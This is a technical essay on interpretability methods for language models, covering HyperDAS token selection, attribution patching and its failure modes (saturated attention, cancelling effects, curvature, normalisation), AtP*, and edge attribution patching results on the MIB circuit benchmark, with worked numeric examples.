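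A single reflection can't change the subspace very much, because it leaves in place everything at right angles to $v$, which includes at least 127 dimensions of a 128-dimensional subspace. The subspaces that a trained HyperDAS model uses for two different variables therefore share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors $v$ cluster by attribute, with very similar vectors for a city's latitude and longitude. They take this as a sign that each attribute has its own subspace, but whatever separates country from language has to come from the two or fewer dimensions in which their subspaces differ, or from the choice of tokens.

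### From weights to pairs of tokens

HyperDAS trains with the same cross-entropy loss as DAS. On its own, this loss tends to produce interventions that copy the last token of the source name into most of the base prompt. Sun and colleagues therefore add a sparsity loss. For each source token, it adds up the weights over all base tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\begin{cases}\sum_b G_{b,c} & \text{if } \sum_b G_{b,c} > 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

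Here $C$ is the number of source tokens. In the example, "Paris" totals 1.35 and is penalised, while "love" totals 0.20 and isn't. Averaging over the two source tokens gives a loss of about 0.68. The weight on this loss is zero for the first half of training and then rises steadily to 1.5, so HyperDAS can find a working intervention before it has to concentrate on a few tokens.

For evaluation, HyperDAS has to turn the weights into definite choices. It sets a pair's weight to 1 if it is the highest in both its row and its column, and to 0 otherwise. Each base token then has at most one source token, and each source token at most one base token. In the example, only the pair of "nna" and "Paris" remains, and the other two base tokens keep their own vectors.

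Setting the weights to 0 or 1 is a useful check on the training. Sun and colleagues compared models with no sparsity loss, a moderate amount and too much. All three scored about 94% with fractional weights, but only the model with a moderate amount still worked after this step. Too much sparsity loss had led to replacements that blended many source vectors. The loss allows this because a blend takes only a little from each source token, so the total weight on each one can stay below 1.

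### Results on RAVEL

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL with five kinds of entity. They compared it with multi-task DAS, which trains a rotation to change the target attribute and preserve the others, but always intervenes at the last token of the entity's name. Each score below is the average of RAVEL's cause and isolation scores, in percent, at the best layer between 10 and 15. The symmetric version of HyperDAS, described below, treats base and source tokens alike.

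| Entities | Multi-task DAS | HyperDAS | Symmetric HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 66.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Nobel laureates | 74.8 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Occupations | 69.4 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Physical objects | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Verbs | 77.0 | 96.0 | 62.6 |
| Average | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

About four-fifths of HyperDAS's gain comes from cities and verbs. For Nobel laureates and occupations, the cause score didn't improve, so the only gain was in leaving other attributes unchanged. A single model trained on all five kinds of entity reached 80.7%, lower than separate models but above multi-task DAS.

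One epoch of HyperDAS training on the country attribute took about 2.4 times as much computation as an epoch of multi-task DAS. If both methods need the same number of epochs, HyperDAS takes less computation than fitting multi-task DAS separately at three or more positions. HyperDAS needs 52 gigabytes of memory in addition to the target model, however many attributes it covers, while multi-task DAS needs 4.1 gigabytes per attribute. HyperDAS therefore uses less memory when a researcher trains 13 or more attributes at once, although the researcher could instead train them one after another.

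Restricting or learning the token positions does not remove the search over layers. Sun and colleagues trained HyperDAS separately at every second layer of Llama3-8B, and both methods performed best around layer 15. In the formula for the number of fits, HyperDAS replaces the factor $P$ with about 2.4 and leaves $L$ unchanged.

HyperDAS selected more than one token in 53% of cases, whereas the fixed rule always uses one. It consistently selected the name in the source prompt, but its selections in the base prompt varied by layer. At layer 7, it often selected seemingly random tokens or the beginning-of-text token. At layer 15, it selected the name. At layer 29, it often selected the word "is" after the name, or brackets and other syntax in JSON prompts.

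### Finding a variable or steering the network

The network could really store an attribute at the deep syntax tokens, where a rule based on names would miss it, or a vector inserted there could just happen to push the output in the right direction. HyperDAS is flexible enough to find either kind of position, so we can't tell from a high score which kind it found.

An intervention can write an attribute into the network at a token position where the network doesn't store its own value. The clearest example is the marker at the beginning of the text. It comes before every word, so in a left-to-right model its vector is the same for every prompt and can't encode Vienna's country. Inserting the vector from "Paris" there can still affect the answer, because all later tokens can attend to it. The same applies to an opening bracket before the name.

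Sun and colleagues describe several safeguards against this risk. The first is a mask that hides part of the base prompt from the hypernetwork. Suppose the prompt is a question about which country Vienna is in, while the description specifies the city's latitude. The intervention should leave the answer as Austria. If the hypernetwork has access to the question, it can learn to do nothing whenever the question and the description don't match. This would give a high isolation score without separating the two attributes. The mask therefore covers every base token from the mention of the queried attribute onwards.

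The mask also prevents HyperDAS from selecting those tokens. If the attribute comes near the end of the prompt, as in "is a city in the country of", they include the final token, so HyperDAS can't find a variable that has already moved there. This may also help to explain its odd choices at layer 29, where much of the relevant information may be in the masked tokens.

The sparsity loss and the one-to-one pairs are further safeguards because they rule out blends of many vectors, but they don't require the base and source tokens to have the same role. For city names with three tokens, HyperDAS took the source vector from the last token in at least 95% of prompts but usually inserted it at the second-to-last token of the base name, where the network hasn't yet processed the whole name. If the variable had a single location, reading and writing it should work at the same place.

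The symmetric version addresses this by randomly reversing the order in which it joins the base and source vectors during training, so the scores can't depend on which is which. For three-token city names, it chose the last token in both prompts. Its score for cities was slightly higher than the ordinary version's, so choosing different positions in the two prompts wasn't necessary for good results there.

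Learned positions therefore explain only part of the improvement over multi-task DAS. For cities, the symmetric version of HyperDAS mostly used the same token as the fixed rule but scored 17 points higher. The subspace is a likely reason, because HyperDAS can adjust it for each pair of prompts, while multi-task DAS uses the same rotation for every pair. When Sun and colleagues removed the hypernetwork's access to the two runs, so that the subspace depended only on the description, the ordinary version's score for cities fell from 82.4% to 76.1%. Some of the gain thus depended on adapting to individual prompts, though the reduced score was still well above the 66.9% for multi-task DAS.

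The symmetric version did much worse on verbs, and its average of 76.9% was barely above that of the fixed rule. Without verbs, its average would be 80.5%, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary version and 75.6% for multi-task DAS. A single symmetric model trained on all five kinds of entity reached only 54.8%. Its isolation scores were at least 94%, but its cause scores were between 2 and 22%, so it had mostly learned to leave the base unchanged. Symmetry can make the selected positions easier to interpret, but it makes training less reliable.

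A researcher can use HyperDAS to suggest token positions and then train ordinary DAS at those positions, with the same positions and one rotation for all input pairs. If ordinary DAS succeeds, the result no longer depends on the hypernetwork. If it fails, the variable may be spread over several tokens, or the hypernetwork may have been steering the output.

### Free-form prompts and generated reasoning

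In a long document, the hard part is deciding which tokens in two texts correspond. Labelled spans require the same parts in the same order, so they don't work for a pair of reports where one gives the cause before the event and the other gives it afterwards. HyperDAS doesn't need a fixed order, but it has to score every pair of tokens, which means 3,600 pairs for two 60-token prompts and a million for two 1,000-token prompts. Sun and colleagues tested it on short prompts about a single entity, so their results don't show how well it would select a token among so many.

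Choosing token positions is also harder when the model generates reasoning before its answer. Suppose a model generates a 500-token explanation and then answers D. At the final token of the original prompt, it may not have computed the answer yet. At the last token before the answer, it may just be copying the letter from its explanation. A search limited to only one of these positions could miss the point in the explanation where the model selected D.

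Positions are also hard to match because the base and source explanations can differ in length and steps. Even a swap at the right token may not change the answer if the earlier text still states the old result. The researcher can let the model write a new continuation after each swap, but then every test takes hundreds of forward passes instead of one. Keeping the old continuation takes less computation, but any later sentence that repeats the original answer can restore it.

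## Attribution patching as a cheap score for every site

Attribution patching gives every site a rough score from a few passes through the network. The score estimates the effect of a full-vector swap without carrying out the swap. A researcher can therefore look at the whole grid before deciding where to fit, whereas rules for layers and token positions reduce the number of fits by leaving most of the grid unexamined.

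### Replacing the swap with a gradient

Let $h$ be the vector at one layer and position, and let $M(h)$ be a number calculated from the network's output. A typical choice is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, where a logit is the network's score for a token before it becomes a probability. A full-vector swap changes $h$ from $h_{\text{base}}$ to $h_{\text{source}}$. If $d = h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}$, and $g$ is the gradient of $M$ at $h_{\text{base}}$, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

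$$M(h_{\text{base}} + d) - M(h_{\text{base}}) \approx g^{\top} d$$

Each entry of $g$ is the rate at which $M$ changes with the corresponding entry of the vector, and each entry of $d$ is how much that entry changes in the swap. The estimate is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of $g$ and $d$.

Nanda proposed this in *Attribution Patching* as a fast substitute for activation patching, calling the base prompt "corrupted" and the source prompt "clean". In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) insert values in the other direction, so their clean prompt is the base, but the formula is the same.

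For an example with two dimensions, take $h_{\text{base}} = (1, 2)$ and $h_{\text{source}} = (3, 0)$, so that $d = (2, -2)$.

| Metric | Gradient at the base | Estimate | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3h_1 - 2h_2$ | (3, −2) | 10 | 9 − (−1) = 10 |
| $h_1 h_2$ | (2, 1) | 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

The first metric is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere and the estimate is exact. For the second, the estimate has the wrong sign, because the gradient gives the effect of raising $h_1$ while $h_2$ stays at 2, but the swap also lowers $h_2$ to 0. Transformers contain many products of this kind, because attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds the second-order term that the formula leaves out. In this example that term is −4, and adding it makes the estimate exact.

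### Three passes for 1,560 sites

Scoring one pair takes three passes:

1. A forward pass on the source, which produces $h_{\text{source}}$ at every site.
2. A forward pass on the base, which produces $h_{\text{base}}$ at every site.
3. A backward pass on the base, which produces $g$ at every site.

The backward pass gives the gradient at every site in the grid because backpropagation computes each layer's gradients from those of the layer above. Scoring each site then requires only one dot product, which takes very little time.

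With 26 layers and 60 token positions, real swaps need 1,560 altered forward passes per pair. Reusing the layers below each swap and the columns to its left, as described earlier, reduces this to the equivalent of about 400 full passes. Attribution patching takes three passes, or four according to Nanda, who counts a backward pass as two forward passes. Even with reuse, the sweep therefore takes at least 100 times as much compute as attribution patching.

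For a single layer and a 60-token prompt, however, real swaps are already cheap compared with DAS. The 312,000 altered passes for the whole grid and 200 pairs take about as much computation as eight full-length fits, and the grid contains 31,200 fits. Kramár and colleagues likewise write that their method offers no benefit for large components in short prompts. Gradient scores become more useful as the number of candidates grows:

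| Candidates | Altered forward passes per pair with real swaps |
|---|---|
| Every layer and position, 60 tokens | 1,560 |
| Every layer and position, 1,000 tokens | 26,000 |
| Every layer, with every source position paired with every base position, 60 tokens | 93,600 |
| Every single entry of every vector, 60 tokens | 3.6 million |

Attribution patching needs three passes in each case, although passes on longer prompts take more time. Three are enough even for the row with paired positions because, once the source vectors and the gradients are in memory, the estimated effect of inserting the vector from source position $c$ at base position $b$ is $g_b^{\top}(s_c - h_b)$, which requires no further passes. The factor of $P^2$ that made this search take years with DAS therefore adds only dot products. But vectors from unrelated positions differ a lot, and the approximation tends to get worse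 as $d$ grows.

Attribution patching saves even more compute when the components are small. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold speedup for scoring each attention head at each position in GPT-2 XL with a 100-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, too many to test each one with a real swap.

### Choosing what to differentiate

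The metric determines what the scores measure. On the banana pair with both changes, a successful swap of the answer pointer changes the output from D to C, so a natural metric is the logit of C minus the logit of D. For the answer token, the corresponding metric is the logit of F minus the logit of D. Each variable needs its own metric and so its own backward pass, whereas a single set of real swaps can be scored for both.

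The first score minus the second estimates how much the swap changes the logit of C minus the logit of F, which indicates whether the swap favours the pointer's prediction or the token's. The two scores are identical on pairs that change only the position of the correct option.

The metric can change a lot without the network giving the predicted answer. Suppose the logits on the base are 6 for D, 2 for C and 2 for B, and after a swap they are 1, 2 and 5. The logit of C minus the logit of D has risen from −4 to 1, but the network outputs B instead of the predicted C. The site would get a high score and an IIA of zero on this pair.

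Damage to the network can have a similar effect. Nanda points out that when the logit difference should go from $-x$ to $x$, a swap that makes all logits equal brings it to zero. This is half the full effect, although the network no longer prefers either answer. A researcher who sees a site recover 50% of the difference therefore needs to check which answer became more likely.

Attribution patching can't use IIA as its metric because IIA has no useful gradient. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the output is true when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Swapping both neurons from the input *p* = 1, *q* = 1 into *p* = 0, *q* = 1 raises the sum from 0.60 to 1.88 and changes the output to true. But a tiny change to either neuron leaves the output false, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. With the sum as the metric, the estimate is 1.28, which equals the actual change.

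Some smooth metrics fail for the same reason. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) explain that KL divergence from the unaltered output can't be used because it is at its minimum on the base run, where its gradient is therefore zero. The log probability of the base answer has almost the same problem. If the network already gives D a probability of 0.99, the gradient is only about a hundredth that of a logit difference.

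The log probability of the counterfactual label C works better. When D has nearly all the probability, the gradient of log *p*(C) nearly equals the gradient of the logit difference C − D. DAS trains on this log probability, so the score estimates how much a full-vector swap would reduce the DAS loss.

The guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends logit differences because most patching effects are roughly additive in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. Kramár and colleagues used log probability in their experiments. They warn that a logit difference depends on the researcher's choice of alternative answer, which may be arbitrary when several continuations are plausible. In the multiple-choice task, the high-level model specifies the alternative, so this problem doesn't arise.

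The source prompts matter as much as the metric. Mueller and colleagues note that if the source prompt in the indirect-object task swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. Parts of the network used to select between the two names in the sentence might then get low scores.

### From scores to a shortlist

Gradient scores are too rough to replace DAS, or even real swaps, but they can narrow the search before either:

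1. Score every site on sensitive pairs, with the counterfactual label in the metric.
2. Average the absolute scores over the pairs and keep the highest-scoring sites.
3. Carry out real full-vector swaps at those sites and measure their effects and IIA.
4. Run DAS at the sites that do best, and test the result on new pairs.

Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues both take absolute values, although Syed and colleagues score edges rather than sites. Without absolute values, a site that raises the metric on half the pairs and lowers it on the other half would average to zero. The signed average is still worth keeping because it shows which sites consistently lower the metric and so push the network away from the predicted answer.

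Suppose a researcher scores the full Gemma grid for both variables with 200 pairs. This takes 400 forward and 400 backward passes. Real swaps at 50 sites take another 10,000 forward passes. Running DAS at five sites per variable with ten subspace sizes takes 100 fits, or a little over an hour and a half at 59 seconds each, compared with 21 days for the whole grid. The DAS fits still take almost all the time, so faster scoring would hardly help. It makes more sense to use extra computation to test more sites with real swaps.

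The researcher runs real swaps only on sites with high scores. They can rule out a useless site this way in 200 forward passes, but they miss any good site with a low score. Kramár and colleagues therefore judge each method by the computation it takes to find and confirm the components with the largest real effects.

"AtP*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" compares attribution patching with several searches that don't use gradients. The tests used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and scored single neurons or parts of attention heads at each position. One of the searches swaps random subsets of components and estimates each component's effect by comparing subsets that include it with subsets that don't. Another swaps components in blocks and then searches the blocks with the largest effects. Both depend on effects being roughly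 additive when several components are swapped together.

Attribution patching needed less computation than any of these alternatives. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated text, so it didn't need a carefully matched pair. But these experiments covered small components, whereas DAS usually works on the residual stream. Nanda found the estimates good for attention heads and most layer outputs in GPT-2 small but bad for whole residual-stream vectors, although the general pattern across the grid was still visible.

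The accuracy of attribution patching also varies between models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, the correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.97 in one model and 0.10 in another. A researcher can check the estimates for a new model by running real swaps at both the top-ranked sites and a random sample of sites.

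The shortlist usually has to be longer than the number of sites the researcher wants to find. *Weight Patching* (2026) applies the same approximation to swaps of weights instead of activations. Screening took a few seconds, compared with hundreds to thousands of seconds for exact swaps. The 20 attention heads with the highest gradient scores included about two-thirds of the 20 with the largest real effects, so a shortlist of 20 would have missed about a third of the heads that mattered most.

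Neighbouring layers at one token position can also crowd out other positions. In Llama-3-70B, the final token carries the position of the correct drink for 19 consecutive layers, and all 19 could rank near the top. A researcher who keeps 20 sites might then keep only one from the rest of the prompt. Keeping the best few layers at each token position avoids this, and DAS doesn't need to be run on all 19 layers to establish that the variable is there.

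The third step can still miss a site where two variables cancel, as in the XOR example, so the choice of pairs matters, as it does for any filter based on full-vector swaps.

### Scoring a subspace

DAS swaps only part of a vector, and the gradient can estimate the effect of that too. If the rows of $R$ span the subspace, the matrix $P = R^{\top}R$ projects any vector onto it. The swap adds $Pd$ to the base vector instead of $d$, so its estimated effect is

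$$g^{\top} P d$$

In the product example above, the estimated effect is 4 for swapping only $h_1$ and −2 for swapping only $h_2$, and both estimates are exact. They add up to the 2 predicted for the full swap, but the full swap actually has an effect of −2. First-order estimates always add up over orthogonal directions, even when the real effects don't.

This additivity makes it possible to find the best subspace without gradient descent. The average estimate over the pairs is

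$$\mathbb{E}\left[g^{\top}Pd\right] = \operatorname{tr}(PS), \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[g d^{\top} + d g^{\top}\right]$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the symmetric part of the average of $gd^{\top}$ matters because $P$ is symmetric. Among all subspaces of *k* dimensions, the one spanned by the eigenvectors of $S$ with the *k* largest eigenvalues has the largest average estimate, which equals the sum of those eigenvalues.

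*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) solves the same maximisation for image classifiers. Its method, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), uses the activation where the formula above uses the difference $d$ between source and base. The version with $d$ is derived mathematically, and the paper's experiments don't test how well it works for interchange interventions.

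One eigendecomposition gives a subspace of every size. The best 16 dimensions are also the first 16 of the best 32, which isn't true of separate DAS fits. With 200 pairs, at most 400 eigenvalues differ from zero, so the method can't determine which 1,152 dimensions to choose. Adding directions with negative eigenvalues lowers the estimate.

The formula maximises the change in the metric, but an alignment must also leave other variables unchanged. Suppose the metric in the two-neuron network is $h_1 + h_2$, and every pair changes *p* from 0 to 1 while *q* stays the same. The gradient points 45 degrees from the first neuron's axis, and the activation difference points 20 degrees from it, in the direction of *p*. The top eigenvector lies halfway between the two, at 32.5 degrees.

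Swapping along this eigenvector raises the sum by 1.35, more than the 1.28 from swapping the whole vector. But the direction also contains some of *q*. With *p* = 0, *q* = 1 as the base and *p* = 1, *q* = 0 as the source, the swap raises the sum from 0.60 to only 1.65, so the network outputs false where the algorithm outputs true. Swapping along the correct direction raises it to 1.88, and the network correctly outputs true. Adding pairs in which *q* rises and falls equally often wouldn't help, because the gradient is constant and the changes in *q* cancel out in $S$.

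The method can also find structure in noise. For a single pair, the largest eigenvalue is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(g^{\top}d + \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert\right)$$

which is positive unless $g$ and $d$ point in exactly opposite directions. In 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated vectors typically have a dot product of about 1/48 of the product of their lengths, while the best single direction scores about half that product. Nearly every site will therefore seem to have a useful subspace. Averaging over many pairs reduces the problem, but the researcher still has to score the chosen subspace on pairs that played no part in choosing it.

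The leading eigenvectors may also favour the easiest cases. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) finds that PRCA's leading directions in image classification tend to benefit the classes with large margins first. Accuracy levelled off as more directions were added, and it returned to its original value only when directions with negative eigenvalues were included. For the answer pointer, a similar bias could produce a subspace that moves some option positions well and others badly.

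A simpler version uses the gradient alone as a one-dimensional subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) does this for the indirect-object task, at the last token after layer 8. Its metric is the difference between certain later heads' attention to the two names, and the gradient is the direction that shifts their attention most for a given distance. The paper compares this direction with ones that DAS finds. Such a specific metric was possible because earlier work had already identified the heads.

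In a search for a new variable, $R$ could be initialized with the eigenvectors instead of a random matrix. DAS would then start from directions that affect the predicted answer, and training on the counterfactual labels could remove what belongs to other variables. It would take an experiment to tell whether this saves training steps or leads DAS into a worse local optimum.

### Gradient scores and circuits

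Most of the evidence for gradient scores comes from circuit discovery. Syed and colleagues' method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores the edges between attention heads and other components by applying the formula above to the activation that passes along each edge. It then keeps the edges with the highest absolute scores.

"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" (2023) compared edge attribution patching (EAP) with automated circuit discovery (ACDC), which prunes edges one at a time using real swaps. It used three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand: indirect object identification, completing the documentation of Python functions, and continuing a range of years with a larger number. With a lower cut-off for keeping edges, each method recovers more of the known circuit but also includes more edges from outside it.

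EAP had the best trade-off on two of the tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the best on the third. EAP's success was surprising because its estimates were rough, explaining only 27% of the variance in the real effects on the Python task. But a good ranking only requires that the important edges score higher than the rest. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the result on the Python task, which supports using gradient scores first and real swaps second.

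The circuits that served as the correct answers were themselves imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, and a new task has no known circuit to compare with. The circuit track of the MIB benchmark avoids this by testing how the network behaves when only the circuit runs normally. Mueller and colleagues replace everything outside the circuit with its values on a source prompt and measure how much of the original logit difference remains:

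$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full network}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

A circuit with $f = 1$ has the same logit difference as the full network. The table gives the circuit-model distance, which is the average distance between $f$ and 1 over circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, so lower is better. IOI is the indirect-object task, and dashes mark runs that took too much computation.

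| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | School science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Real swaps of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attribution patching on whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

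The version with integrated gradients averages gradients from five points between the two inputs. It takes several times as many passes as plain EAP. It did best on average across the benchmark, but the table shows that the extra passes don't always help.

Real swaps did much worse than gradient estimates on Qwen, even though they measure each edge's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They could only run the real swaps on fewer examples, and exact effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many edges change together. The first reason also applies to a shortlist, because 200 pairs with approximate scores may rank sites better than 10 pairs with exact ones.

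Scores for whole components produced poor circuits, partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges, which makes the circuit large. This result depends on the measure. For the 2025 shared task, Arad and colleagues also report the area under $f$, which is higher for circuits that raise performance. On this measure, component scores with integrated gradients reached 1.87 on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, compared with 1.05 for the corresponding edge scores.

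Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track of the shared task. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP. It also used gradient scores to initialise a slower method that learns which edges to keep, and combined the two approaches. The combination reached a distance of 0.04 on multiple choice in Qwen, compared with 0.05 for the best earlier method.

Another team dropped edges whose scores changed sign between random resamples of the data. Together with other changes to how edges were selected, this worked well on most tasks but reached only 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, where plain EAP had 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and note that they didn't compare running times. Resampling would be easy to add to a search for alignment sites, because it can reuse the stored scores for each pair without running the network again.

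*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks components without source prompts. It computes gradients with respect to the network's weights on paraphrases of the same prompt, then scores each component by its share in the directions these gradients have in common. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, its rankings were about as good as EAP's or better. The method avoids the work of designing matched pairs, but without a source prompt it can't trace the effect of changing a particular variable.

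All these results concern components that matter for a behaviour, not sites that hold a named variable. A circuit for the multiple-choice task has to include whatever reads the colours, compares them, finds the right option and copies its letter. A high score shows that the logit difference depends on a component, but not whether the component carries the answer pointer, the answer token or the colour yellow. MIB scores circuits and causal variables in separate tracks, so success in the circuit track is weak evidence of how many DAS fits gradient scores could save in the causal-variable track.

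A direct test would rank every site by its gradient score, then run DAS on sites from across the ranking, including the bottom. Running DAS only on the top-ranked sites would not reveal variables that the scores had missed.

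## When gradient scores discard a site that matters

A shortlist based on gradient scores omits an important site if that site's score is too low. Saturated attention, cancelling effects, curvature and normalisation layers can each push the score close to zero.

### Saturated attention

An attention head gives each token a score and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. The softmax is saturated when one score is so far above the rest that its token gets nearly all the weight and small changes to the scores barely change the weights.

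Suppose a head chooses between two tokens whose scores on the base are 8 and 0. The weight on the second token is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{8}} \approx 0.0003$$

A swap at the second token raises its score from 0 to 10, and its weight becomes $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. If moving all the attention to this token would raise the logit difference by 5, the swap raises it by 4.40. The slope of the weight at the base is $w(1-w)$, also about 0.0003, so the gradient estimate is this slope times 10 times 5, or 0.017. The real effect is more than 260 times as large.

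Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-12B on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys that changed the attention weights a lot when swapped. The problem could affect the heads a researcher is looking for, because a network that reliably picks the right option may attend to it almost exclusively.

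### Effects that cancel

A vector can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can have opposite signs. Suppose a swap directly raises the logit difference by 10 and a later layer's response lowers it by 9, so the real effect is 1. If the gradient is exact for the direct path but overestimates the later layer's response by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the real effect.

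In the earlier XOR example, the full-vector swap itself had no effect. Here the swap works and only the estimate fails.

Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons whose scores improved most after they corrected for cancellation. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, while the median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred between paths through later layers.

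### Curvature between base and source

The gradient gives the metric's slope at the base activation, but that slope can change between the base and the source. Syed and colleagues moved the activation of one connection in a small network from its base value to its source value and recorded the logit difference along the way. The curve flattened, so a straight line from the starting point overestimated the effect. In a search, that overestimate would waste one test. If the curve instead starts flat and then steepens, the gradient underestimates the effect, and the search could discard a site that matters. The saturated head is an extreme case of this.

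Zhang and Wang found that the curvature can't be predicted from the component itself, for example from the shape of a neuron's activation function, because most of it comes from the layers above. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors of more than 750%.

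### Normalisation layers

Transformers rescale a vector, roughly by dividing it by its length, before passing it to each component. Suppose the base vector is (10, 0), the source vector is (0, 10), and the metric is 5 times the first coordinate after rescaling. Replacing the base vector with the source vector changes the rescaled vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the metric falls from 5 to 0.

The gradient at the base is zero. Raising the first coordinate also lengthens the vector, so the rescaled value stays at 1. A tiny change to the second coordinate hardly alters the length. Attribution patching therefore estimates no effect.

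Nanda recommends treating the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. With the divisor fixed at 10, the estimate is 5 × (0 − 10)/10 = −5, which is exact. This works because the two vectors have the same length. If the source vector were twice as long, the estimated change in the second coordinate would be twice the real one.

The fix adds no passes. Kramár and colleagues expect it to help most with residual-stream vectors, which can have similar lengths but quite different directions. They leave the experiment to future work.

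### How far the scores are off

The weak fit that Syed and colleagues found on the Python task in 2023 ($R^2 = 0.27$) is for edges in one very small model, a four-layer attention-only transformer. The result doesn't cover swaps of whole residual-stream vectors.

The weak correlation between the estimates and the real effects can by itself explain why the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues take to mean that the estimates are about twice as large as the real effects. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the two standard deviations must be nearly equal. A uniform doubling would also have been harmless, since it leaves the ranking unchanged.

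Zhang and Wang measured the error in GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M. The median relative error was 4 to 5% for attention heads, 33 to 35% for neurons before their activation function, and 42 to 45% for residual-stream vectors.

### AtP*

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, corrects for saturation and cancellation separately. For saturation, it recomputes the softmax and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

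1. Store every head's queries and keys on the base and on the source.
2. Replace one query or key with its source value and recompute the attention weights.
3. Multiply the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights.

In the example above, the weight rises by 0.88 and the gradient with respect to it is 5, so the estimate is 4.40, which equals the real effect. Recomputing the weights separately for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. AtP* avoids this because changing one key's score leaves the other weights in the same proportions. The whole correction takes less computation than two forward passes.

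For cancellation, AtP* uses a procedure called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and then averages the absolute estimates. Suppose the component in the cancellation example is in a network with 26 layers, and only one later layer responds to it. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 24 gives 0.1. AtP* divides the sum by 25:

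$$\frac{10 + 0 + 24 \times 0.1}{25} \approx 0.50$$

The score rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which could be enough to shortlist the component. GradDrop needs 26 backward passes in this network, or the equivalent of about 13.5 if the code reuses intermediate results.

On the Barcelona prompt, recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement for attention components, while GradDrop recovered a few neurons with large effects. GradDrop is less necessary in a search over many prompt pairs, because cancellation depends on the particular pair and averaging absolute scores over pairs already reduces it. For such searches, Kramár and colleagues recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

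The softmax correction is hard to apply to the sites in a DAS search, because a query or key enters one softmax directly, whereas a residual-stream vector feeds every head in the layers above. Recomputing the softmax in all those heads would amount to doing the real swap.

### Gradients along the path

Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between base and source, can correct for saturation. In the softmax example, the gradients at the midpoints of five equal steps give an estimate of 4.46, close to the real 4.40, because some of the points lie where the softmax isn't saturated.

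Applying this method to one component at a time makes little sense in a search, because ten points take ten forward and ten backward passes per component, while a real swap gives the exact effect in one forward pass. Zhang and Wang estimate that the method would take about 25 GPU-days per task for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. They use it as a standard of accuracy for smaller models.

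The version that did well in the MIB benchmark's circuit track moves all the activations together, so the compute it needs doesn't depend on the number of components. Zhang and Wang point out that this changes what each score measures, because the score also includes interactions with the other activations' changes. This version may keep a saturated site from being discarded, but it can also attribute the effects of changes elsewhere to a site.

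### Relevance propagation

Relevance patching, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the gradients in the backward pass with propagation coefficients. In relevance propagation generally, the coefficient for an activation function can be the ratio of its output to its input instead of its slope at that input. The score is still the activation difference multiplied by the result of the backward pass.

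Common versions of relevance propagation for transformers hold the divisor in normalisation layers constant, which removes the error in the (10, 0) example. Many also hold the attention weights constant, which would make the error for the saturated head worse, because the change in its key would get a score of exactly zero.

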